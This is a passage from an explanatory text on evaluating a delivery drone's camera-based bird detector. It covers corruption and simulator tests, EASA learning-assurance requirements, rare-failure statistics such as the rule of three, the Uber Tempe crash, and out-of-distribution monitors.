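In fog, the company's detector misses 32 per cent of birds on average over five severities. Its five miss rates add up to 160, compared with 228 for the reference detector, so it makes 70 per cent as many errors (160/228 = 0.70). Averaging this ratio over every distortion gives one overall score. Dividing by the reference detector's total prevents distortions that are hard for every model from dominating the score. For object detectors, researchers often report mean average precision instead, averaged over all distortions and severities.

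The results at each severity level are more useful to the company than the average. If the company requires 80 per cent recall, its detector passes at severity 2 and fails at severity 3. Weather forecasts don't use this severity scale, so the company has to convert severity 3 into visibility in metres before it can decide when to ground the fleet.

Distance is one reason why artificial fog can be misleading. In a standard model of fog, each pixel is a mixture:

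pixel = t × clear scene + (1 − t) × colour of the fog

The share t of the scene's contrast that remains visible falls exponentially with distance. If contrast halves every 200 metres, a bird at 50 metres keeps 84 per cent of its contrast and one at 400 metres keeps 25 per cent. A program that adds a uniform grey layer uses the same t for the whole picture, so it makes the test too hard for near birds or too easy for distant ones.

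The effect of blur also depends on the object's size. Averaging each pixel over a 5-by-5 block hardly changes a car 200 pixels wide, except at the edges, but it removes 80 per cent of the contrast of a wing one pixel thick. Severity levels chosen for everyday photographs may therefore be far too harsh for distant birds.

Corruption tests are poor predictors of accuracy under natural shifts. The 50 ImageNet networks studied by D'Amour and colleagues varied widely in accuracy on pixelated images but hardly at all on ObjectNet, so choosing the one that was most accurate on pixelated images would barely have improved the ObjectNet score. Simulated exposure changes were also a poor guide to the real ones in ImageNet-ES.

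The tests are still useful for comparing detectors on a specific known problem, such as sensor noise, and for finding roughly where performance begins to collapse. The system of Cima and colleagues should fly only in weather that permits visual flight, so thick fog is outside its declared domain. A fog test can show how quickly the system's performance drops after it leaves that domain, and therefore how soon it would need to detect that it had left.

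### SimD3 and the limits of simulated scenes

A simulator can place fog correctly because it has the distance to every object. Pandat and colleagues used the game engine Unreal Engine 5 to build SimD3, a set of 178,639 labelled images for training drone detectors. It includes 15 drone models, eight of which carry loads such as boxes, bags or guns, and eight bird models that flap, glide and turn. Six virtual cameras together give a 360-degree view of settings such as cities, parks and countryside.

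The simulator can render the same scene in light haze and dense fog with every object in the same position. If a detector finds a drone in one version and misses it in the other, the fog must be the reason. Real filming almost never allows such a clean comparison. The simulator's bounding boxes are also exact, even when a person could hardly see the drone. SimD3 has 10,210 images with fog and 6,742 with snow. Pandat and colleagues report that early experiments found noticeably worse detection in these conditions, but they do not give scores for each level of severity.

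They tested a standard YOLOv5 detector and a modified version that gives more weight to informative parts of the image. For the tests on real images, they added DUT Anti-UAV, a collection of real drone photographs, to the training data. The table gives mean average precision at a required overlap of 0.5:

| Training images | Test images | Standard | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimD3 | SimD3 | 0.961 | 0.975 |
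| SimD3 and DUT Anti-UAV | DUT Anti-UAV | 0.645 | 0.823 |
| SimD3 and DUT Anti-UAV | LRDD, unseen real images | 0.232 | 0.379 |
| SimD3 and DUT Anti-UAV | VisioDECT, unseen real images | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Although the modified detector had been trained on some real photographs, it found only about 37 per cent of the drones in each unseen real dataset, compared with about 96 per cent in the simulated images. Its score in simulation was therefore almost no evidence of how well it would do in new real settings.

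These results do not show whether the simulated images helped, because Pandat and colleagues did not train a detector on DUT Anti-UAV alone and test it on the same two unseen datasets. The experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms from birds. Every image in the SimD3 training and validation sets used in these experiments contained a drone, so none tested how the detector responds to a bird alone in the sky.

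A simulator has its own operating domain, which its builders choose. Eight bird models cannot represent every species, and drones that fly in programmed circles and spirals do not move like a drone in a gusty wind. The virtual camera may also lack the real camera's noise and sharpening halos. Any of these differences could make a simulated bird easier or harder to detect than a real one.

A company can check its simulator by recreating real flights. It might film 100 encounters with birds, rebuild each one in the simulator, and compare which birds the detector misses. If the detector misses the same 20 in both, the simulator is probably useful for similar encounters. If it misses 20 in each but not the same 20, the totals match by coincidence, and the simulator is a poor guide to which scenes are dangerous.

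### Automated search for failing scenes

A developer can also use a simulator to search for failures automatically. The developer gives a program the parameters of a scene, such as the bird's position, the sun's height and the fog density. The program renders the scene, runs the detector and records the detector's confidence that the bird is there. It then changes the parameters in whichever direction lowers that confidence, and repeats this until the detector misses the bird.

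A search guided by near misses can be much faster than random testing. If the detector fails in one of every 10,000 possible scenes, 10,000 random scenes have only a 63 per cent chance of including a failure. If the detector's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.55 as the bird gets closer to the sun in the image, the search will keep moving the bird towards the sun and may find a failure within a few dozen scenes. If confidence stays at 0.9 until it drops to zero, there are no near misses to guide the search, and it is no better than random testing.

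A search is designed to find failures, so its results do not measure how often the detector fails in general. If 400 of its 1,000 scenes end in a miss, that does not mean the detector misses 40 per cent of birds. Some failures may also depend on unrealistic features of the simulator, such as a bird partly inside a cloud of solid white, so someone has to look at the failures and recreate the plausible ones with real images.

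Subset simulation can find rare failures and estimate how common they are. The program renders 1,000 random scenes and keeps the 100 in which the detector's confidence is lowest. It makes small changes to these to generate 1,000 new scenes that are at least as difficult, and again keeps the hardest 100. If the detector misses the bird in all of the hardest 100 scenes of the fourth round and no others, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. This takes about 4,000 scenes, while 4,000 random scenes would have only a 33 per cent chance of including a failure.

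The estimated failure rate depends on the assumed distribution of scenes, so if the company wrongly assumes that birds rarely fly near the sun, the estimate will be wrong too. Stefani and colleagues cite work that combines subset simulation with a statistical model of how operating parameters depend on one another, so that the program spends less time on implausible combinations.

### What European regulators ask for

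EASA addresses the gap between training and use through what it calls learning assurance. Its concept paper defines this as planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the part containing the network performs as required, with enough generalisation and robustness. Conventional aviation software starts from written requirements that engineers can trace through the code, but a network's behaviour comes largely from its data, so much of the evidence has to concern the data.

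The paper asks developers to define the parameters of the operational design domain and to have experts review whether the list of parameters, their ranges and the links between them are correct and complete. Developers must collect data that match the domain and use separate training, validation and test sets. The test data must cover the whole domain with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".

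A representative test set can be incomplete. If birds appear in one frame in a thousand, a representative test set of 10,000 frames has about ten frames with birds, which is far too few to test bird detection. Adding 1,000 bird frames makes the set more complete but less representative. The company can keep two test sets, or give the extra bird frames less weight when it calculates the average.

Other objectives apply to the trained model. In slides from its research project on approving machine learning, EASA (2024) lists requirements to "provide quantifiable generalisation guarantees", check them on the test set and verify robustness in adverse conditions. A statistical bound from a held-out test could support such a guarantee, but only for conditions that the test images represent.

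The documents leave the method largely to the developer. Werner and colleagues note that EASA does not specify tools or processes, and according to the project's slides, tools for checking completeness are lacking. Stefani and colleagues describe an earlier demonstration by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in which engineers judged coverage by looking at a chart of the data. Two companies could therefore both claim complete coverage after very different amounts of testing.

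None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal's scope as data-driven systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

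A delivery drone that dodges birds without waiting for its operator would probably count as Level 3 (advanced automation). The 2024 concept paper and the November 2025 proposal do not cover that level. EASA (2026) began to explore it in a draft third issue of the concept paper, released in June 2026 and open for comments until 12 August. The future rules could still matter to the delivery company's supplier, because EASA includes manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among the parties its rulemaking will affect.

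Under the 2024 paper, EASA will not initially accept networks trained on labelled data in aircraft components that need either of the two highest assurance levels, even with good test coverage.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Tests built from a list of parameters can reveal gaps only in conditions that someone thought to include. This limit applies to pairwise tests, corruption tests, simulators and automated search. For example, a search program cannot find that a detector misses birds if its simulator contains no birds.

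EASA asks for experts in integrating the system and in developing the network, but these experts may know very little about birds. It would help if the company also asked an ornithologist and the staff who watch its flights, and checked records of bird strikes. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what their system should not be used for, and whether their evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases. Answering those questions might lead applicants to consider birds even if the original list left them out.

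Broader categories can cover objects that nobody names. Stefani and colleagues describe a proposal to represent objects as generic volumes instead of listing every kind. If the drone must avoid any solid object wider than 10 centimetres on a collision course, the requirement includes herons, balloons and kites. Generic volumes only partly solve the problem for tests, because a camera detector responds to how an object looks. If it finds a plain grey block, that is weak evidence that it will find a heron.

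The company can also estimate how incomplete its list is. Suppose people review footage from 500 flights, note every kind of object they see, and find ten kinds that appeared on only one flight each. A standard method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed then predicts about 10/500 = 0.02 new kinds on the next flight, or one every 50 flights. A company with 1,000 flights a day should therefore expect its drones to meet many objects not on its list. The estimate assumes that the next flights resemble the reviewed ones, so a figure based on June footage could be much too low for the autumn migration.

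## Field trials and the estimation of rare failures

A field trial can include things that nobody thought to list, because its test cases come from the real environment. If the delivery company flies its drones on their actual routes, it samples the deployment distribution, which includes any herons, balloons and glare that occur there.

Some teams stage encounters instead of waiting for wild birds, as Fujii and colleagues did with trained hawks. However, a stand-in can be easier or harder to detect than what it replaces. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*, describes a landmine detector for drone images that researchers at Binghamton University tested on both harmless real mines and 3D-printed copies. Precision, recall and mean average precision were 75 to 80 per cent for the copies, but 60 to 70 per cent for the real mines.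 Small differences in paint, or a letter cut into the real mines, may explain the gap. Staged encounters can show whether a drone can dodge a hawk, but measuring how often it meets a bird it cannot detect requires unplanned encounters.

### Shadow operation and staged release

In shadow operation, a new system runs during real flights and logs what it would have done, but does not steer. The delivery company could install its new detector on drones that already rely on a human observer to avoid collisions, then compare the detector's log with what was in the sky.

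Logging the reports of a drone's bird detector without acting on them adds almost no danger and gives a direct count of false alarms. But it cannot show whether evasive manoeuvres would have worked. If the drone had turned left when the detector first reported a bird, every later image would have been different, and the bird might have changed course too. Logging also doesn't show the danger of acting on a false alarm, which could make the drone swerve towards a wall.

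The company needs a staged release to test the manoeuvres. It could first let the detector steer a few drones over empty fields, with an observer ready to take over, then move to one suburb, and later to more places with fewer observers. Before each stage, it should decide which results would stop the expansion. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock suggest that pilot studies may be an essential step before self-driving cars come into wide use. They also want regulators to plan from the start to revise their rules as evidence comes in.

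### Finding the birds that the detector missed

A detector's log contains its false alarms but not its misses. People who review only the alarms can estimate precision but not recall, so they can conclude that a detector has improved when its recall has fallen. When the Binghamton researchers moved from their ordinary test to separately collected images, their landmine detector's precision rose from 57 to 74 per cent while its recall fell from 93 to 24 per cent.

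One solution is to have people review a random sample of the footage in which the detector reported nothing. Suppose the company has 8,000 ten-second clips in which the detector correctly reported a bird, and a million in which it reported nothing. Reviewers watch 5,000 of the million, which takes about 14 hours, and find a missed bird in ten of them. That is 0.2 per cent, so about 2,000 of the million clips probably contain a missed bird. Recall is then roughly 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000), or 80 per cent. Because the reviewers found only ten missed birds, the 95 per cent range is wide, from about 68 to 89 per cent.

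People also overlook ten-pixel birds, so the company may need an independent sensor such as a ground radar. If the radar records 200 birds near the drones and the detector finds 180 of them, the detector's estimated recall is 90 per cent. The estimate is too high if both sensors tend to miss the same birds. Suppose 800 large birds and 200 small ones fly past, and the detector finds every large bird and no small ones. Its true recall is 80 per cent. If the radar records all the large birds but only 40 of the small ones, the detector's measured recall is 800/840, or about 95 per cent. Glare and fog would impair a second camera beside the first as well, so a sensor that works differently is a better check.

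### The rule of three

Once the company can recognise failures, it can work out what a clean record proves. Suppose the detector fails in a share p of encounters with birds, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

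When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. Hoeffding's bound would give a margin of about 2.5 percentage points for the same 3,000 encounters, rather than 0.1, because it must also hold for detectors that fail half the time.

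The 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 10.5 after five. A company that sees one failure therefore needs about 4,700 encounters in total to make the same claim. It should not restart the count after each failure, because even a poor detector will eventually have a long run without failures.

A detector's true failure rate must be well below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is 1 in 3,000, the detector has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure. If it is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent.

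Suppose a drone meets a bird on a possible collision course once every 20 flight hours. The 3,000 encounters would then take 60,000 flight hours. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying five hours a day, would need 120 days to fly them.

The company could also describe this record as 60,000 hours without a missed bird, which limits the failure rate to 1 per 20,000 flight hours. That figure depends on how many birds there are. If migration makes encounters ten times as common, the limit rises to 1 per 2,000 hours, although the detector is the same. The failure rate per encounter is more likely to stay the same during migration, as long as the migrating birds are no harder to detect.

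The rule also helps the company decide how large to make each stage of a release. After n clean encounters, the expected number of failures in the next m encounters is at most 3m/n, with the same confidence and in the same conditions. For example, after 3,000 clean encounters, the expected number of failures in the next 1,000 is at most one.

Encounters with the same flock or obstacle, like video frames from one flight, provide less information than the same number of independent encounters. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the boom of the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one after the other. Statistically, these collisions are closer to one failure than to two. The collisions alone also don't show whether perception was at fault, because a drone can hit an obstacle it has detected.

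### How many miles a self-driving car would need

The classic use of this calculation is for self-driving cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a self-driving car is no worse takes 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars would have to drive to answer stricter questions, and did the same for injuries and crashes:

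| What the miles should show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

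The second row is larger because the company has to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent. The third row assumes that the cars are 20 per cent safer and that the test should have an 80 per cent chance of showing it.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before cars go on sale. Commercial fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars, so they could cover the same number of miles in fewer years.

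As the table also shows, a claim about crashes needs far fewer miles than a claim about deaths, because crashes are much more common. For the same reason, the delivery company should count the birds its detector misses as well as collisions. Suppose one in 50 of those missed birds hits the drone. Showing directly that collisions occur in fewer than 1 in 50,000 encounters would take 150,000 encounters without a collision. Showing that the detector misses fewer than 1 bird in 1,000 takes 3,000 encounters without a miss, and multiplying by 1/50 gives the same limit on collisions. This works only if the company has good evidence for the figure of one in 50.

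### Objects that have not appeared yet

The rule of three covers all encounters together. If the company also wants to know how many will involve something completely new, it can use the Good-Turing estimate, the ecologists' method mentioned earlier for judging how complete a list of objects is.

Suppose people have logged 2,000 objects that came near the drones, and 30 of these belong to kinds that appear only once in the log. If one object is picked at random, the chance that the rest of the log contains no others of its kind is 30/2,000, or 1.5 per cent. The Good-Turing estimate is that 1.5 per cent of future objects will be of kinds not in the log.

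To derive this, let pᵢ be the probability that an object is of kind i. The chance that kind i is absent from n − 1 objects and then appears next is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected share of new kinds:

expected share of new kinds = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once among n objects is

expected number seen once = Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

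The second sum is exactly n times the first, so dividing the number of kinds seen once by n estimates the share of new kinds without requiring the individual probabilities. The difference between a log of n − 1 objects and one of n hardly matters when n is 2,000. If another ten kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives the estimate a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

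If an estimated 1.5 per cent of objects are of new kinds, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is hard to reach. Even a detector that never missed a familiar object, such as a crow or gull, could meet that rate only if it missed no more than 0.1/1.5, or about 1 in 15, of the objects of new kinds.

The estimate assumes that the objects are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. A fair that releases 40 balloons in one afternoon breaks this assumption. Balloons no longer count as a kind seen once, although the company met them on only one occasion, so the estimate will be too low. Counting each kind at most once per flight reduces this problem. The log must also include objects that the detector missed, or the most unfamiliar kinds may never enter it. The estimate also depends on how finely kinds are defined, since a log that separates every species of gull will have more kinds seen once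 than one that groups all gulls together.

New seasons and routes change the distribution. If 10 per cent of the objects in October are migrating birds of kinds absent in June, the share of new kinds will be about 0.9 × 1.5 + 10, or 11 per cent, while the estimate from the June log will still be 1.5 per cent. People face the same change. In autumn 2026, NATO sent up fighter jets in response to unidentified objects in the sky over Lithuania, and Kauno diena's *Gervės ar dronai?* ("Cranes or drones?") discussed the confusion as bird migration increased.

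### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the system had computed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this sequence:

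| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternated between vehicle and other | alternated between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
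| 1.5 | unknown | stationary, partly in the car's way |

The system normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It then treated her as stationary or, if it had classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, predicted that she would travel along that lane.

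The system was also poorly designed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. It predicted paths partly by giving each object a goal, such as following a lane, but it gave no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still extrapolate the movement of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one. It also gave no goal to objects in the class "other", and it ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

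The sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop, so it would have to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the point of impact.

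According to the NTSB's *Highway Accident Report*, Uber's system did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to keep the car from reacting violently to false alarms. The system also did not brake hard when braking could reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it. Uber relied on the human operator to take control in such an emergency.

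The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down until about one second before the crash. The NTSB identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and found that Uber's inadequate oversight of its operators had contributed. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one (Fortune, 2019).

The sensors detected the woman, but the system's unstable classification of her contributed to the crash, as did the prediction software, the braking rules and the arrangements for supervision. The conditions were within the limits Uber had set for its tests, which allowed night driving on urban roads at up to 45 miles per hour. A field trial that scored only whether the sensors found an object would have recorded this encounter as a success. The delivery company should therefore also log each bird's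 predicted path and the manoeuvre the drone would have made.

### A drone that looked like a crow

In September 2026, an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California tested whether counter-drone systems would mistake a drone for a bird. The drone, the O1 from the American start-up Ornadyne, is shaped like a crow and flies by flapping its wings. Autonomy Global's *As The Crow Flies* reports that Ornadyne built it to hide among the birds that counter-drone software treats as noise.

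The public evidence about the drone concerns radar, although news reports said it had evaded "sensor detection". *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection* (Nieberg, 2026) reproduces an Air Force photograph from the exercise. Its original caption says the O1 showed it could imitate a bird's flight profile "to modern radars", and does not mention cameras. Ornadyne's co-founder said in a military press release that both people and counter-drone systems can mistake the O1 for a bird, but he did not name the sensors. *Каждая ворона может оказаться вражеским дроном* (Antipov, 2026) notes that the organisers did not disclose the sensors, the distances or the number of errors, and that the result rests mainly on the company's own account.

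Radar can recognise ordinary drones partly by the way spinning propellers change the reflected signal. The O1 has no propellers, so radar cannot use that cue. A camera uses different cues, and the exercise does not show how well a camera detector would do. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a failure rate for the radars either.

The O1 also breaks the rule of three's assumption that future cases will come from the same mix as those tested. If an airport's system detects 3,000 ordinary drones in a row, the resulting upper limit on its miss rate no longer applies when an intruder chooses a drone because it looks like a bird. This is less of a problem for the delivery drone, since birds don't try to fool its detector.

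### Evidence after an update

A clean field-trial record for one version of a system doesn't prove that a retrained version is equally safe. Retraining changes the weights, and D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with nearly identical scores on ordinary test data can behave differently in new conditions even when only their random seeds differ.

Frequent updates can make it impossible to show that failures are rare if each version has to be tested from scratch. The fleet of 100 drones has about 750 encounters in 30 days. If the company updates its detector every month, even a perfect record for the current version only supports the claim that its failure rate is below 3/750, or 1 in 250. Kalra and Paddock describe the same problem for cars. As the cars improve, confirming a change in performance will take many millions of miles.

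Running the new version on recorded encounters is a useful first check. After the Tempe crash, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But this was one encounter, and the developers knew about it when they revised the software. Once a company has used recorded failures to improve a detector, they are no longer a held-out test, so rerunning them can show that old faults were fixed but cannot rule out new ones.

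The company can keep more of its old evidence by running both versions on the same new flights, with the new one in shadow operation. The new version can fail only where the old one also fails or where the old one succeeds and the new one does not, so

failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of old version + rate of new failures

Reviewers only have to check the moments when the old and new versions give different outputs. Suppose the old version had no failures in 3,000 encounters, and a comparison over another 3,000 finds no case in which only the new version fails. The old version's failure rate and the rate at which only the new version fails are then each at most 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Together, these limits put the new version's failure rate at no more than 0.2 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence because either limit could be wrong. The comparison still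 takes 120 days at the fleet's usual rate, but it needs far less human review than a fresh trial.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the detector. If an independent sensor recorded how often birds approach the drones and what kinds of object appear, those figures remain valid after a detector update, but they become outdated when the seasons or the routes change.

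## Recognising unfamiliar inputs during operation

A drone that has passed its field trials will still meet objects and conditions that the trials did not include, and nobody can label its images while it is flying. A runtime monitor checks whether a system's inputs or outputs are trustworthy while the system operates. Most monitors compute a score from a single image or bounding box and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

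The score usually measures how unfamiliar the input is, which is a different matter from whether the model gets it wrong. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on other collections that shared some of its classes. Their best classifier was right on 97.9 per cent of held-out pictures from the familiar collection and 93.3 per cent of pictures from a new one. For 1,000 pictures from each, that gives:

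| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar collection | 979 | 21 |
| New collection | 933 | 67 |

A monitor that recognised unfamiliar pictures perfectly would flag all 1,000 from the new collection, even though the classifier labels 933 of them correctly. It would also miss the classifier's 21 errors on familiar pictures.

Unfamiliarity predicts error better when the object belongs to none of the detector's classes. The delivery company's original detector has no "bird" label, so any class it assigns to a bird is wrong.

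### Four scores for a single input

A monitor can use numbers that the network already computes. In these formulas, z_i is the raw score for class i, and f is the list of features just before the network's last layer:

| Score | Formula | Sign of an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest value of e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j) | low |
| Energy | −ln Σ e^(z_i) | high |
| Mahalanobis distance | √[(f − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ)], for the class with the nearest mean μ | high |
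| Nearest-neighbour distance | length of f − f*, where f* belongs to the k-th closest training example | high |

Li and colleagues date the softmax and Mahalanobis scores to 2017 and 2018, and the energy score to 2020.

The bird in the earlier example had raw scores of 3, 1, −1 and −2. Its maximum softmax probability is 0.86 and its energy is −ln(20.1 + 2.7 + 0.4 + 0.1), or −3.1. A clear picture of a drone with raw scores of 9, 7, 5 and 4 has the same softmax probability, but its energy is −9.1. Energy therefore keeps information about the size of the raw scores that softmax discards. This doesn't help if an unfamiliar object also produces large raw scores.

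The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the average of a class, relative to how much that class normally varies. The matrix S holds the variances of the features and the correlations between them. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features. For drones they average 5 and 2, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An unusual drone has the values 9 and 2, and a bird has 6 and 4. By ordinary distance, the bird is closer to the average drone (2.2 against 4). The Mahalanobis distances are

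drone: 4/2 = 2

bird: √[(1/2)² + (2/0.5)²] = 4.0

so a threshold of 3 accepts the drone and flags the bird.

This score works best when the features of each class form a single bell-shaped cloud. The nearest-neighbour distance doesn't require this, but the drone has to store features from many training examples and search them for every box. Both distances also depend on what the network learned. Because it was trained to separate aircraft, drones, masts and wires, it can give a bird almost the same features as a drone, and then no distance between features will show that the bird is unfamiliar.

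### What a 5 per cent false-alarm rate costs

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of familiar inputs the monitor accepts against the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts, as the threshold varies. The area equals the chance that a random familiar input scores higher for familiarity than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. If four familiar inputs score 9, 7, 6 and 3 and two unfamiliar ones score 5 and 2, the familiar input scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

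Another common measure, the false positive rate at 95 per cent true positive rate (FPR95), is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs. The name is confusing because a "positive" here is a familiar input. An FPR95 of 20 per cent means that the monitor misses a fifth of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar ones.

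A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate flags 5,400 frames in an hour of flying with no unfamiliar objects in view. Suppose instead that one frame in 1,000 contains an unfamiliar object and the FPR95 is 65 per cent, meaning that the monitor misses 65 per cent of unfamiliar frames at this false-alarm rate. It then flags about 38 of the 108 unfamiliar frames and 5,395 familiar ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are correct.

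The company could require three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm. This would reduce false alarms to about 13 or 14 an hour if they were independent from frame to frame, but neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms come in runs and the number would be higher. The rule would also delay every correct alarm.

### Results for near and far inputs

Researchers call unfamiliar images "near" if they resemble the known classes and "far" if they have little in common with them. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, compared 21 scores on several collections, using a strong classifier trained on ImageNet. The table gives the FPR95 of whichever score did best on each collection:

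| Unfamiliar images | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2 |
| NINCO, checked by hand to exclude ImageNet classes | 16.9 |
| Textures | 21.2 |
| Places | 25.3 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0 |

Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Annotators kept a picture only if they agreed on what it showed. The set is difficult because people had already mistaken these pictures for known classes. A bird that looks like a drone poses a similar problem.

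The results are optimistic because the best score differed between collections, and a company has to choose a score before it knows what its drones will see. But some of the older collections include pictures of ImageNet classes by mistake, which makes monitors look worse than they are.

Which unfamiliar images are harder to recognise depends partly on the model. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR95 (lower is better) of 60.9 per cent on NINCO and 18.2 per cent on textures for a method that uses an image-and-text model. The classifier tested by Rozumnyi and colleagues, however, did slightly better on NINCO than on textures.

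Image-and-text models can also compare a picture with the names of things outside the class list. The monitor computes the share of the picture's total similarity that goes to known names and flags the picture if the share is low. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, which gave about 19,600 extra names. Adding them lowered one model's FPR95 on their pictures from 71.8 to 51.3 per cent. Using the correct names of the unfamiliar objects lowered it to 6.0 per cent, so the model could recognise most of these objects once their names were on the list. A delivery company could therefore gain a lot by listing likely lookalikes such as gulls, kites and balloons, although the list would still omit objects that nobody anticipated.

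### When the detector returns no box

These scores can also fail for object detectors, because a monitor that scores boxes has nothing to score when the detector returns none. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the standard benchmark for this task. A detector trained on driving scenes returned no box above its threshold in 59 per cent of the images in one test set of unfamiliar objects, and AUROC and FPR95 excluded those images. Both metrics also count an alarm on any wrong box as a success, so a monitor can get credit for rejecting a false "car" in a picture where the detector missed the camels.

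Montoya and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether systems find the unknown objects themselves. For detectors trained on 20 everyday classes, near objects included foxes, bears and zebras. The systems correctly identified about 14 per cent of near unknown objects on average. For the most distant objects, they identified about 3 per cent with scores based on the detector's outputs and 9 per cent with scores based on its features. Near objects were easier to find than distant ones, but the detectors also mistook them for known classes more often. The comparison is imperfect because the detectors tested on the most distant objects were trained on driving scenes instead of everyday ones.

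Lowering the detector's own threshold would give the monitor more boxes to examine but would also cause more false alarms. The company could also score every part of the image, whether or not it contains a box. Cima and colleagues suggest measuring brightness and contrast locally, since glare can hide an aircraft in one corner of an otherwise good picture. This check can show when the camera is blinded, but not when the detector misses a sharp, well-lit bird.

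### Why no method works for every unfamiliar input

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that, without restrictions on the data, no method can learn from familiar examples alone to recognise unfamiliar ones. By their definition, a method succeeds if its error approaches the lowest achievable level as the number of familiar examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

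One obstacle to recognising unfamiliar inputs is that they can look identical to familiar ones. For example, the same ten-pixel blob may sometimes be a drone and sometimes a bird. The best decision depends on how often it is each, but a system cannot learn this from training data that contain no birds.

Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a detection method can still misclassify them. If no training image shows a fixed-wing drone, such drones may be unfamiliar, or they may belong to the familiar distribution but be so rare that the sample missed them. The training data would be identical in both cases, so the method would make the same decision and be wrong in one of them. More data might resolve this case, but any finite sample leaves others unresolved.

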